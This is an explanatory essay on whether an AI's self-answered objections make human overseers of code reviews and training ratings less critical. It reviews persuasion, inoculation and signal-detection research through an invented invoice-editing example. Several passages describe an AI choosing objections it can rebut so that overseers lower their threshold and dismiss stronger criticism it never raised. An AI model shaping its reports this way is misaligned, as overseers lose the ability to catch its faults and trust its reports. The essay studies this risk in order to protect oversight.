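# Do AI self-objections make human overseers less critical?

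## What is a self-objection, and how could it weaken an overseer's scrutiny?

A self-objection is an objection that an AI system raises to its own answer in the same output. Sometimes the system also rebuts it. When it does, the person who has to approve the answer gets both the objection and the reply from the same source. This may make the person more willing to accept the answer and less inclined to check it.

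Suppose a programmer at a company with a billing website writes a change that lets customers edit their invoices, and an AI system reviews the change before it goes live. The AI concludes that the change is safe. It then raises the objection that two edit requests might arrive at the same moment and one might overwrite part of the other. It answers that the code takes a lock, which makes the second request wait until the first has finished. The AI is right about the lock, but it never mentions permissions. The code doesn't check that the person editing an invoice owns it, so any logged-in customer can edit anyone else's.

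The person reading this review is an overseer, someone who judges an AI output in order to approve, correct or reward it. The overseer has seen a doubt and a sound reply to it, and the review looks as if its writer searched for problems. The overseer could easily conclude that because this objection has an answer, the others do too.

The missing permission check is a realistic choice of fault. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks missing authorization fourth, up from ninth a year earlier. The fault is also hard to see because it is an absence of code, as Duarte, Oke and colleagues explain in *ABSENTIA* (2026). No line looks wrong, and the same lines would be correct in an application where invoices were shared documents. They collected 30 published access-control flaws. Two standard code scanners found none, and an AI agent that searched without a set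 procedure found 3. The same model found 19 when it followed a procedure that required it to go through the application one entry point at a time and work out what each should allow.

People miss these faults too. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 coding sessions in which developers worked with AI assistants. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One noticed that an AI-written profile page let any user update any profile, and the other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns. So the overseer of the billing change might well miss the hole even without a self-objection, and the question is whether the paragraph about the lock makes a miss more likely.

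### Answered and open objections

The billing review contains an answered objection, which is a self-objection followed by the system's own rebuttal. With an open objection, the system raises an objection or makes a case for the opposite answer, and leaves the reader to weigh it. The open version of the same review would read, "Two requests might collide here. Check whether the lock covers this path before approving." This leaves the check to the overseer, whereas in the answered version the system claims to have done it. An open objection can still misdirect an overseer, who might spend twenty minutes on the lock and none on permissions. But the two forms plausibly affect readers quite differently, so evidence about one shouldn't count as evidence about the other.

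It is unclear how common answered objections are in AI outputs. The nearest counts cover a broader category, defensive writing. For *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026), Chang had a recent GPT model expand 25 short business drafts into reports of about 500 words. A second model counted 59 defensive additions, a category that includes denials of claims nobody had made and answers to objections nobody had raised. In one run, without being asked, the writing agent set up another agent to look for points open to criticism, and the resulting concerns appeared in the report.

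*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what triggers this by asking models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers. The revisions had more unsupported qualifications than the originals when the prompt asked models to check the claims, but not when it asked them to polish the prose. The increase was largest when the prompt asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Most of this material is caveats ("these results do not establish..."), which weaken a claim, whereas an answered objection defends one. Neither paper therefore gives a rate for answered objections, but they do show that some current models add text aimed at a critic, particularly when the prompt mentions one.

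### Why people judge AI outputs

One reason is approval before use. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product that uses a team of AI agents to review each proposed software change. The agents comment, but approval is "still a human call". In one case the agents flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as incorrect. That is a good record, but it covers only the faults the agents reported. It doesn't show how often they miss faults like the one in the billing example.

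Human reviewers are under strain. Anthropic says code output per engineer grew 200% in a year and describes customers whose changes often get "skims rather than deep reads". Anthropic is promoting its own product here, but independent survey evidence also suggests that checking is patchy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without a close look. Even careful developers check selectively, and a review that appears to have dealt with the difficulties gives them a reason to focus elsewhere.

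The other reason is training. In the basic scheme, people rate AI outputs or pick the better of two, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the AI system to earn higher predicted scores. The human rating can also serve directly as the reward. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that the researcher Fabien Roger proposed: the system picks one of two answers and writes a justification, an evaluator states how likely the answer is to be right, and that probability becomes the reward. The reward therefore tracks the truth only as far as the evaluator's beliefs do. A mistaken rating pushes the system towards producing more outputs of the kind that earned it, while a mistaken approval lets through one bad change.

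Researchers have proposed oversight procedures for cases where the AI system knows more than the person judging it. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer. Experimenters normally assign the consultant its side, so that it argues for the right answer half the time. In open consultancy, the system chooses its own side. The billing review resembles open consultancy with an objection added. The system chose both the verdict and the objection the overseer would read, whereas in debate an opponent chooses the objection.

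### Three claims that need different evidence

"Self-objections weaken scrutiny" could mean at least three things.

An AI that raises and answers an objection to its own answer could make the overseer more likely to agree. A fairly simple test would be to show people the same answer with and without the answered objection and compare how many accept it.

A self-objection could also make the overseer resist later criticism. Suppose the billing change goes live and a colleague asks the next day who is allowed to edit an invoice. The overseer, remembering a thorough review, dismisses the question. Measuring the overseer's agreement on the first day can't show this effect, because the experiment has to include the later criticism. The relevant research is on inoculation, in which people see weakened and refuted attacks on a view before they meet a real one. The overseer would be right to dismiss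 a concern that two requests might collide, since the lock prevents that. The resistance is harmful when the review never answered the colleague's criticism.

Weaker scrutiny could also mean that the overseer checks less. Evidence for this has to come from what overseers do, such as which files they open, whether they run a test, how long they spend, and whether they find faults that the output does not mention. Agreement is a poor measure of checking, because one overseer may approve the change after tracing the code and finding the lock where the review said it was, while another approves because the review sounded careful. A fully persuaded overseer may still run every test because company policy requires it, so persuasion doesn't always reduce checking either.

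The first claim is also less alarming than it sounds, because more agreement does harm only where the answer is wrong. If the programmer had included the permission check, the change would be safe, and an answered objection that made the overseer quicker to approve it might save them an hour of investigating a collision that the lock already prevents. An experiment that reports higher acceptance without separating right answers from wrong ones doesn't show whether the readers were worse off.

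### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives a way to make that separation. Count it as a hit when an overseer flags a wrong answer, and as a false alarm when they flag a right one. Write H for the share of wrong answers flagged and F for the share of right answers flagged. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two formulas:

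$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the model behind the formulas, every answer arouses some suspicion, wrong answers arouse more on average, and the overseer flags any answer that arouses more than a threshold amount. Discrimination, d', is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by wrong answers and by right ones. It measures how well the overseer tells them apart, and zero means not at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A higher c means the overseer needs more suspicion to flag an answer.

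In this invented example, an overseer who sees no self-objections flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The table compares this with two ways answered objections might lower the share of wrong answers flagged to 45%.

| | H | F | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No self-objection | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Answered objection, criterion moves | 0.45 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
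| Answered objection, discrimination falls | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

When the false-alarm rate F drops to 0.11 along with the hit rate, discrimination stays near 1.1 and the criterion c rises from 0.29 to 0.68. The overseer tells flawed answers from sound ones as well as before, but is more reluctant to flag any answer and so flags fewer of both kinds.

Whether that shift is bad depends on the stakes. Suppose the overseer sees 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Before the shift, they miss 40 wrong answers and raise false alarms on 180 right ones. After it, they miss 55 and raise 99 false alarms. Correct judgements rise from 780 to 846, but misses also rise by more than a third. The higher overall accuracy is an improvement if a miss does about as much harm as a false alarm. But with 15 more misses and 81 fewer false alarms, the shift does more harm than good once a miss is more than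 5.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. Missing a security hole that lets any customer edit any invoice surely exceeds that threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which scores the checking of AI-assisted work in the same way, describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes.

In the last row of the table, the overseer catches fewer wrong answers and gets nothing in exchange, which is roughly what one would expect if they had stopped looking where the faults are. The right remedy depends on whether this has happened or the overseer's threshold for reporting a fault has shifted. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in threshold, and remedies based on this diagnosis would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see the faults.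 Likewise, a reminder that misses are serious might move an overseer's threshold back, but it can't supply the evidence in a file they never opened.

This kind of criterion shift appears in real data, at least among AI judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation attached. With a plain justification, the average rejection rate fell from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right ones. The criterion moved towards acceptance, average discrimination showed no clear change, and overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Because these were models reading ordinary explanations, the result doesn't establish that people reading self-objections behave the same way, but it shows that judges can catch far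 fewer errors while their overall accuracy barely changes.

Comparisons between studies need to account for how each defines a hit. Cai and colleagues count accepting a right answer as a hit, which reverses the sign of c, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also defines hits as accepting correct advice. The formulas also assume that suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If it isn't, a change in threshold alone can appear as a change in d'.

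Another problem, which no formula fixes, is that a hit means only that the overseer flagged a wrong answer, not that they found the error. If they send the billing change back because they distrust the lock, that counts as a hit, even though the permission hole is still there when the programmer resubmits.

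## Are messages that answer the other side more persuasive than one-sided ones?

Messages that answer the other side are slightly more persuasive on average, but the effect varies a great deal from one message to another. Most of the evidence comes from research on speeches, advertisements and public information, dating back to the Second World War. It bears on the claim that a self-objection makes an overseer more likely to agree, because researchers mostly measured what people believed or intended after reading a message, not how carefully they had checked it.

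Researchers call a message one-sided if it gives only the case for its conclusion, and two-sided if it also includes arguments against it. A two-sided message is refutational if it rebuts those arguments and non-refutational if it mentions them without rebutting them. An AI review that raises an objection and answers it has the structure of a refutational message. A review that leaves the objection open is closer to the non-refutational kind, but the match is loose, because an advertisement that admits a drawback is still meant to sell the product, whereas an open objection is meant to make the reader check something.

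### The wartime experiments

In research for the US War Department, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield studied how its films and broadcasts affected American soldiers' opinions. They reported the work in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). One experiment used a message arguing that the war against Japan would be long. Some soldiers got only the arguments for that view, while others got a version that added opposing arguments but still argued for the same conclusion.

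The researchers then compared changes in opinion by the soldiers' initial views and intellectual ability. According to a summary that the Social Science Research Council printed in 1949, the two-sided version worked better on soldiers who initially disagreed, and on more able soldiers regardless of their initial views. It did worst with less able soldiers who already agreed, and may even have moved them slightly away from the position it argued for.

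The overseer who opens the billing review expecting to find a fault most resembles the soldiers whom the two-sided version moved. If overseers behaved like those soldiers, a two-sided message would sway the person whose doubts are most useful. But the experiment varied only whether opposing arguments appeared, so it can't separate the effect of rebutting an argument from the effect of mentioning it. Later research suggests that whether a message rebuts opposing arguments or only mentions them matters more than the reader's starting opinion.

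### Rebutting an argument compared with mentioning it

By the 1980s there were enough experiments to combine in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. In *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, Allen (1991) noticed that experimenters had been using "two-sided" for both refutational messages, which answer the opposing arguments they mention, and non-refutational messages, which don't. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages and non-refutational messages were less persuasive, so pooling all the two-sided messages would have averaged a positive effect with a negative one.

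Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) compared the three types directly in *Testing a model of message sidedness* and found the same ordering, with consistent effects across 17 different messages. Using many messages matters because researchers who test only one message on one topic can't tell whether including a rebuttal made the difference or whether that particular rebuttal was a good one.

The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a larger meta-analysis in 1999, covering 107 studies and about 20,000 people. He restated its main averages in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). These averages are correlations (r) between the type of message people received and how much it persuaded them. An r of zero means one-sided and two-sided messages were equally persuasive, and a positive r means two-sided messages were more persuasive.

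A correlation of 0.08 is hard to picture. It helps to convert it into d, the distance between the average opinions of the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

A correlation of r = 0.08 corresponds to a difference of 0.16 standard deviations (d = 0.16). If 50 in 100 readers would accept a conclusion after a one-sided message, and opinions follow a normal curve, a shift of that size would raise the number to about 56.

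| Message, compared with a one-sided one | Studies | Average r | Readers in 100 who accept, if 50 would accept the one-sided message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refutational | 42 | 0.08 | 56 |
| Non-refutational | 65 | −0.05 | 46 |

Compared with a one-sided message, one that rebuts an opposing argument persuades about six more readers in 100, and one that mentions the argument without rebutting it persuades about four fewer. The gain from rebuttal is smaller when most people would have agreed anyway. If 90 in 100 would accept the one-sided message, a rebuttal adds two or three more.

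In the previous section's invented example, an overseer flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Suppose an answered objection raises the overseer's threshold for flagging by the same 0.16 standard deviations and changes nothing else. The overseer then flags 54% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, missing 46 of every 100 wrong answers instead of 40. That shift is well under half the one in the earlier example, which raised misses to 55. The calculation gives only a rough idea of the effect's size, because it treats a shift in soldiers' or voters' opinions as if it were a shift in a reviewer's suspicion.

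It also assumes that the rebuttal helps wrong conclusions as much as right ones. These averages can't be used to test that because they don't separate right conclusions from wrong ones.

### Credibility and discounting

Readers can find a writer more honest without being persuaded. Much of the research on credibility comes from advertising, where the typical two-sided message admits a flaw in the product. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of this research found that people rated the source of a two-sided advertisement as more credible, had fewer negative thoughts in response to it, liked the brand better, and were more inclined to buy.

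The last two results seem to conflict with O'Keefe's negative average for messages that leave an objection standing. This may be partly because of what advertisers choose to admit. In *When transparency pays off*, Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano (2022) write that two-sided advertisements usually praise the product's more important features and concede something about the others. A hotel that admits its rooms are small doesn't give anyone a strong reason to stay away, whereas an argument against a policy, in a speech for that policy, challenges the speech's conclusion. Eisend's averages also need some caution because the data could include several results from the same group of participants, which is why O'Keefe left those averages out of a later review.

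The usual explanation for the gain in credibility is discounting, an idea from the psychologist Harold Kelley. When someone praises a car, the listener takes the praise as a sign that the car is good. If the listener learns that the speaker is trying to sell the car, that offers another explanation for the praise, so the listener gives it less weight. But a wish to sell doesn't explain why the speaker would also mention that the car has rust. Admitting this makes the speaker seem more honest, so the listener trusts the praise somewhat more.

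Allen tested this discounting explanation against the Elaboration Likelihood Model, in which people who are willing and able to think hard about a message respond to the quality of its arguments, while others rely more on surface cues. Allen used the model to predict that the effect of a two-sided message would depend on whether the audience already favoured its conclusion. Under the discounting explanation, two-sided messages should be more persuasive in general. The results fitted the discounting explanation and not the model's prediction. This is also a reason not to rely on the difference that Hovland and colleagues found between soldiers who agreed and soldiers who disagreed.

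Discounting can't be the full explanation, though. A speaker who raises an objection without rebutting it has also admitted something and should gain credibility too, yet on average such messages persuade less than one-sided ones. O'Keefe's explanation is that this speaker "as much as offers reasons to oppose the advocated view". Raising an objection can make the source look fair, but it also gives the reader a reason to disagree. A rebuttal takes away most of that reason, and the source still looks fair.

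How much of this carries over to an AI review depends on what the reader suspects. Readers need a reason to discount a message, and a programmer may not think that an AI reviewer has anything to gain by persuading them. Three studies by Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this matters. Two-sided advertisements raised people's intention to buy, by making the advertisements more credible, only among consumers who were sceptical of advertising. Less sceptical consumers trusted both kinds of advertisement equally, and the sceptics trusted two-sided advertisements as much as everyone else did.

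This pattern is worrying for oversight because overseers who already trust the AI would be unaffected, while suspicious ones would lose some of the caution that made them useful. But the advertisements conceded drawbacks, so the evidence applies more to caveats and open objections than to answered ones. A shopper's general distrust of advertising also differs from an engineer's doubt about a particular piece of code.

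### How much the average varies

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) compares the effect of including opposing arguments with the effects of 29 other choices a writer can make, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. The research covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The typical choice made a difference of about r = 0.10. Including opposing arguments made the smallest average difference of the 30, at −0.002, because the gain from messages that refute those arguments and the loss from messages that only mention them almost exactly cancel.

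The spread of results matters more for predicting the effect of a particular message. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, the range where the next similar study's result will probably fall. For two-sided messages, it runs from −0.277 to 0.273. If 50 out of 100 readers would accept the one-sided message, that range corresponds to between 28 and 71 accepting the two-sided one.

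Mixing the two kinds of two-sided message accounts for some of this spread, but probably not much, because their averages differ by 0.13 and the interval is 0.55 wide. Specifying the conditions more closely usually didn't make the direction of the effect predictable either. Across all the choices in the review, O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 52 statistically significant averages that applied under one stated condition, such as a particular type of message or audience. For 49 of them, the prediction interval still included effects in both directions. So even if answered objections increase acceptance on average, one in a particular review could easily have no effect or reduce acceptance.

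The averages may also be too high. Meta-analyses are more likely to miss studies that find little effect, and many experiments in this field were small. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that an experiment needs 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = 0.10, but the median study had 161. By the same calculation, an experiment would need about 1,200 participants to detect the refutational average of 0.08.

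These figures measure only the difference between two versions of a message, and both versions may persuade nearly everyone. An AI review that says a change is safe may get most overseers to approve it with no self-objection at all, which would leave little for an answered objection to add. But O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that small effects can have large consequences at scale, and a company that runs every code change past an AI reviewer is working at scale.

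### When acknowledging the other side doesn't help

In a more recent set of experiments, the two-sided format did not help. Psychologists recruited 1,124 people who believed that homeopathy works. They gave most of them a description of individual studies that favoured homeopathy, along with an explanation that the evidence as a whole shows it to be no better than a placebo. They wanted to persuade people of the scientific consensus without hiding the studies that disagree with it.

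Only the third experiment, with 516 participants, included a group that read the consensus alone. That one-sided message changed the most minds. Three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse. The fourth did not differ significantly from the one-sided message, but that doesn't show the two were equally good.

This isn't a clean test of refutation, because the message described the favourable studies as outweighed, which is weaker than showing what was wrong with them. It also gave believers evidence for their own side that some of them may not have had. An AI that raises an objection the overseer hadn't thought of takes the same risk. If it replies only that most of the evidence points the other way, the overseer may have more doubt than before.

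The fourth version showed people the favourable studies, asked them to rate how much they trusted research on homeopathy, and then told them about the consensus. With the rating in the middle, this order made people 18 percentage points more likely to end up disbelieving in homeopathy than the reverse order did. Without the rating, the order made no clear difference. The researchers' explanation is that people who had just rated the research as trustworthy found it harder to dismiss the consensus. If that is right, a review tool that asks for a trust score halfway through an AI's answer could change how users respond to the rest.

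In a series of studies, the psychologists Mengran Xu and Richard Petty tested messages about topics on which people hold strong views, such as face masks. Messages that acknowledged the reader's own position made people with strong attitudes report more openness to the opposing side than one-sided messages did, but didn't change their attitudes. Xu and Petty regard openness as an important step towards changing one's mind, but some of their questions could also measure a general liking for the message. An overseer's decision is closer to attitude than to openness, since the overseer either approves a code change or sends it back to the programmer. Greater openness might still affect whether an overseer who is about to reject an answer reads it again.

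### Refutational messages from an AI

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, tested refutation with an AI as one of the apparent sources. They showed 543 people in China a false claim that pregnant women should not have the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The one-sided correction gave evidence that the vaccine is safe. The refutational one acknowledged common worries and then answered them. The researchers labelled each correction as coming from the chatbot DeepSeek, China's National Health Commission or an unspecified online source. They asked people how strongly they believed that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine.

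Belief averaged 5.65 out of 7 after the refutational correction and 5.34 after the one-sided correction. The difference is equivalent to an r of about 0.13, which is a little above O'Keefe's average and well within the usual range.

| Apparent source | One-sided | Refutational | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 5.09 | 5.56 | 0.47 |
| Health authority | 5.66 | 5.81 | 0.15 |
| Unspecified | 5.26 | 5.59 | 0.33 |

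The gain was largest for the chatbot, as expected if answering objections makes up for a lack of trust in the source. But the three gains did not differ statistically significantly, and with only about 90 people in each of the six groups, the experiment was too small to settle whether the gain is larger for the chatbot. The results do suggest that an AI label doesn't cancel the advantage of refutation.

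The experiment provides less evidence about why refutation worked. Xu and colleagues found that people rated the refutational correction as more persuasive, and that those who rated a correction as more persuasive also believed it more. But finding a correction persuasive is close to believing it. Participants also barely distinguished a message's persuasiveness from its source's credibility (the two ratings had a correlation of 0.85), so it is hard to tell whether answering people's worries made the arguments look stronger or the source look more honest.

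The correction in this experiment was true, so the result does not show whether an equally confident rebuttal would raise belief in a false message as much.

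## Does reading answered objections make people resist later criticism?

Reading answered objections makes people resist later criticism, at least when the criticism attacks a view they already hold. In some experiments, people also resisted criticisms nobody had answered, which is the most important result for oversight.

Arthur Lumsdaine, one of the researchers behind the wartime film experiments, studied this resistance with Irving Janis in 1953. They gave people a one-sided or a two-sided message, and later a message arguing for the opposite conclusion. People who had received the two-sided message were more resistant to the later one. The psychologist William McGuire pointed out in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961) that a two-sided message contains both reasons for its conclusion and replies to objections. Either could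 have produced the resistance, or it might have taken both. The same ambiguity applies to an AI review that gives reasons for its verdict and then answers an objection.

### How inoculation works in theory

A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it can fight off a strong one. McGuire thought that a weakened argument could do the same for a belief, and his account became known as inoculation theory. Compton (2021), in *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, traces how researchers have understood the process since the 1960s. It goes roughly like this:

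1. Someone holds a belief, such as that everyone should see a doctor once a year.
2. They read an argument against it, in a weak form.
3. They realise that the belief is open to attack. Researchers call this threat.
4. They read a rebuttal, so the argument doesn't change their mind.
5. The threat motivates them to practise defending the belief. They pay attention to arguments that support it and think up more of their own.
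6. When a stronger attack comes, they have replies ready.

McGuire wrote in 1964 that a defence should be "threatening rather than reassuring" to work. He thought people who hear only support for a belief they have never had to defend find that support obvious and take in little of it.

To test this, McGuire and his colleague Papageorgis needed beliefs that people had hardly ever heard anyone attack, so they used health truisms, such as the advice to brush your teeth after every meal. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978) gives the averages from their first experiment, published in 1961. Students worked with either arguments supporting a truism or objections to it with replies. Two days later they read an attack that used the same objections.

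On a 15-point scale, belief averaged 12.62 with no messages and 6.64 after the attack alone. Supportive arguments barely helped, leaving belief at 7.39 after the attack. Refutations kept it just above 10, preventing about 60% of the fall.

This result has held up fairly well. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 679 students at three Dutch universities, using one truism about antibiotics and one about investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the first message.

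| First message | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Supportive | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Refutational | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

After the attack, belief fell by 0.82 points less in the group that read a refutational message than in the group that read no message. But the refutational group started 0.22 points lower, so its belief ended only 0.60 points higher. For the antibiotics truism alone, refutation had no clear advantage over reading nothing.

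People who read the supportive message held the belief most strongly before the attack, but the message barely protected the belief when the attack came. McGuire had found the same in the 1961 paper on supportive and refutational defences, and concluded that a message's immediate effect on a belief is a poor guide to how well it protects that belief. Counting approvals would therefore be a poor way to tell whether answered objections make overseers resist later criticism.

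### Objections that nobody answered

In the billing example, the danger is that an overseer who has become resistant to worries about the lock will also resist the colleague's question about who is allowed to edit an invoice.

McGuire tested for this kind of spread with 168 students at the University of Illinois, who thought they were taking a test of analytical thinking. One message about yearly visits to the doctor rebutted the objections that the visits would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. Another rebutted the objections that they would encourage hypochondria and lead people with symptoms to wait for their next check-up. Immediately afterwards, some students read an attack based on the objections they had just seen rebutted, while others read an attack based on the other pair.

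| Message before the attack | Belief with no attack | After an attack using the refuted objections | After an attack using new objections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Reading refutations alone protected students' beliefs almost completely against the objections they answered, but not at all against new ones. When students also read a supportive message, their beliefs were partly protected against new objections too. The new attack lowered belief to 11.25 instead of 9.94, so the combination prevented about half of the fall.

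An AI review with an answered objection usually supports its verdict as well as rebutting the objection, so it most resembles that combination. The natural comparison is with a review that gives only supporting reasons. In McGuire's experiment, the corresponding scores were 11.25 and 10.54, a difference of 0.71 points.

I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, because students who got both defences read two messages instead of one, and the extra reading may account for some of the difference. The averages are also rough, since some are based on as few as 24 responses. Students who read only a refutation reported weaker belief when there was no attack than after an attack, which is probably chance.

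The defences worked about as well when they came after the attack. Belief averaged 11.66 among students who read a new attack first, and then a supportive message and a refutation of objections the attack had not raised. An overseer might be similarly reassured if they took the colleague's question about permissions back to the AI and got another confident explanation of the lock.

McGuire thought refutation alone had failed because the students had no time to find arguments of their own. An experiment with a week between the defence and the attack fits this explanation. Vinson reports that the attack cut belief from 13.23 to 5.73 among students who had read no defence, but only to 8.70 among those who had read refutations of objections other than the ones in the attack.

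The students in that experiment also rated the credibility of the attacking arguments. The average rating was about 54 out of 70 among students who had read no defence, and 45 among those who had read refutations of the same arguments. It was about as low among students who had read refutations of different arguments, even though they had seen no answer to the ones they were rating.

### What the combined studies show

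The communication researchers Banas and Rains combined 54 comparisons from inoculation research in a 2010 meta-analysis. Inoculation protected people's views better than no message, and better than a supportive message. Fransen and colleagues, who include Rains, give the average effects as f = 0.21 against no message and f = 0.11 against a supportive one. When a study compares two groups of equal size, this measure converts easily into a difference in standard deviations:

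$$d = 2f$$

The averages are therefore d = 0.42 and d = 0.22. The smaller one, which comes from comparisons with a supportive message, is more relevant to self-objections because an overseer whose AI system raises no objection still reads its reasons for the verdict. If 50 in 100 overseers would stand by an approval after hearing a colleague's criticism, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations would raise that to about 59. The 0.22 effect is somewhat larger than the average effect of refutation on initial agreement, but there is less evidence for it because only about half of the studies included a supportive message for comparison.

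Banas and Rains also found that refuting different objections protected people just as well as refuting the ones that later appeared in the attack. The meta-analysis left out McGuire's experiments because his papers reported too few statistics. So later studies support the spread of resistance to other objections, which McGuire found only under some conditions.

Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016), in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, call this "umbrella protection", and it is useful for their purposes. People designing a campaign against smoking can't anticipate everything a teenager's friends will say, so it helps if answering a few arguments strengthens resistance to the rest. They also describe a study in which messages defending condom use led to healthier attitudes towards the risks of binge drinking, which the messages never mentioned.

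The same effect would be a serious problem in an AI review, because the AI could answer one weak objection and leave the overseer less receptive to a much stronger one that it never raised. This could happen without anyone designing the system to do it, if the AI just chose objections it can answer. An AI that has overlooked the missing permission check can't raise it as an objection.

The meta-analysis also found that people who felt more threatened were not more resistant, which fits McGuire's theory less well. Compton suggests that people need to feel a certain amount of threat before they start defending their belief, but that any more makes no difference. That could be right, but we would also expect this result if threat had little to do with resistance. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that an AI review is too reassuring in tone to inoculate anyone.

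Banas and Rains also found that resistance was about the same whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, and that it declined after two weeks. McGuire had instead expected protection against new objections to grow for a while, as people gathered arguments, and then fade. If overseers behave similarly, the effect would be strongest while colleagues are still discussing a recent change and weaker when a fault is discovered months later.

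Resistance could spread in two ways. In McGuire's account, people who have seen their belief challenged look for support. An overseer who did that might open the code that handles permissions and find the hole. But people might also conclude from one successful rebuttal that critics of this position tend to be wrong, which would give the overseer no reason to check the code. The lower credibility ratings fit the second explanation. There is less evidence for the first, since students in the week-long experiment produced only slightly more counterarguments after reading refutations, and the difference could easily have been chance.

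### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Resistance to criticism would do little harm if people resisted bad criticism and still listened to good criticism. The classic experiments can't show whether people make that distinction. McGuire wrote the attacks for the experiments, and afterwards told students that he had prepared the messages without necessarily considering the evidence. The experiments measured how strongly students still held a belief after it was attacked, regardless of the belief's merits.

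One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to look for tuberculosis. Doctors no longer recommend this for the general population. McGuire would have counted a student who learned to resist criticism of yearly X-rays as a success, even though the criticism turned out to have merit.

Researchers have debated a similar problem in training people to spot misinformation. This training grew out of inoculation theory, but it usually teaches people to recognise signs of manipulation, such as emotional or polarising language. Fransen and colleagues consider that a different process from strengthening a particular belief. After training, people correctly identify more false news stories, but this could be because they discriminate better between false and true stories, or only because their criterion has shifted and they are more suspicious of all news.

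Stafford recounts the dispute in *Helping people spot misinformation*. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed data from earlier studies by proponents of the training and found that it made people more suspicious without improving their discrimination. In 2024, a separate team collected its own data and reached the same conclusion. Defenders of the training replied in 2025 with an analysis of 33 of their experiments, covering more than 37,000 participants, whereas the 2023 reanalysis had covered eight studies. They found that the training improved discrimination without generally increasing suspicion.

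Stafford regards the reply as strong evidence but is concerned that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experimenters tended to use false stories with unrealistically obvious warning signs, participants could learn to spot those signs without getting much better at judging real news. Combining the experiments would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove a flaw they share. I think that leaves the question open, although the reply makes it hard to argue that this kind of training never does more than spread suspicion.

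An overseer has to sort sound criticisms of an approved change from unsound ones. The explanation of the lock helps with one criticism, because it tells the overseer why a collision can't happen. If reading it also makes them more likely to dismiss the colleague's question about permissions, they have become more willing to dismiss criticism generally, which is a change in criterion. The explanation contains no information about permissions, so it can't have taught them to tell good questions about permissions from bad ones. Unlike misinformation training, an explanation of one lock in one program isn't meant to teach a skill that people can use on new examples.

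### When the overseer has no view yet

This research is hard to apply to oversight mainly because inoculation protects a belief someone already has. Compton and colleagues treat already holding the belief as a condition for using inoculation. Fransen and colleagues applied this condition strictly in their replication, excluding 188 people who scored below 10 on either truism. They measured belief after the first message, so they also excluded anyone whom the objections themselves had pushed below 10. We can therefore learn little from the results about readers who were unconvinced after reading a rebuttal.

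An overseer who opens the billing review may not have an opinion about the change yet. The review then has to persuade them before it can protect their opinion from later criticism, and the research on two-sided messages is a better guide to whether it will persuade them.

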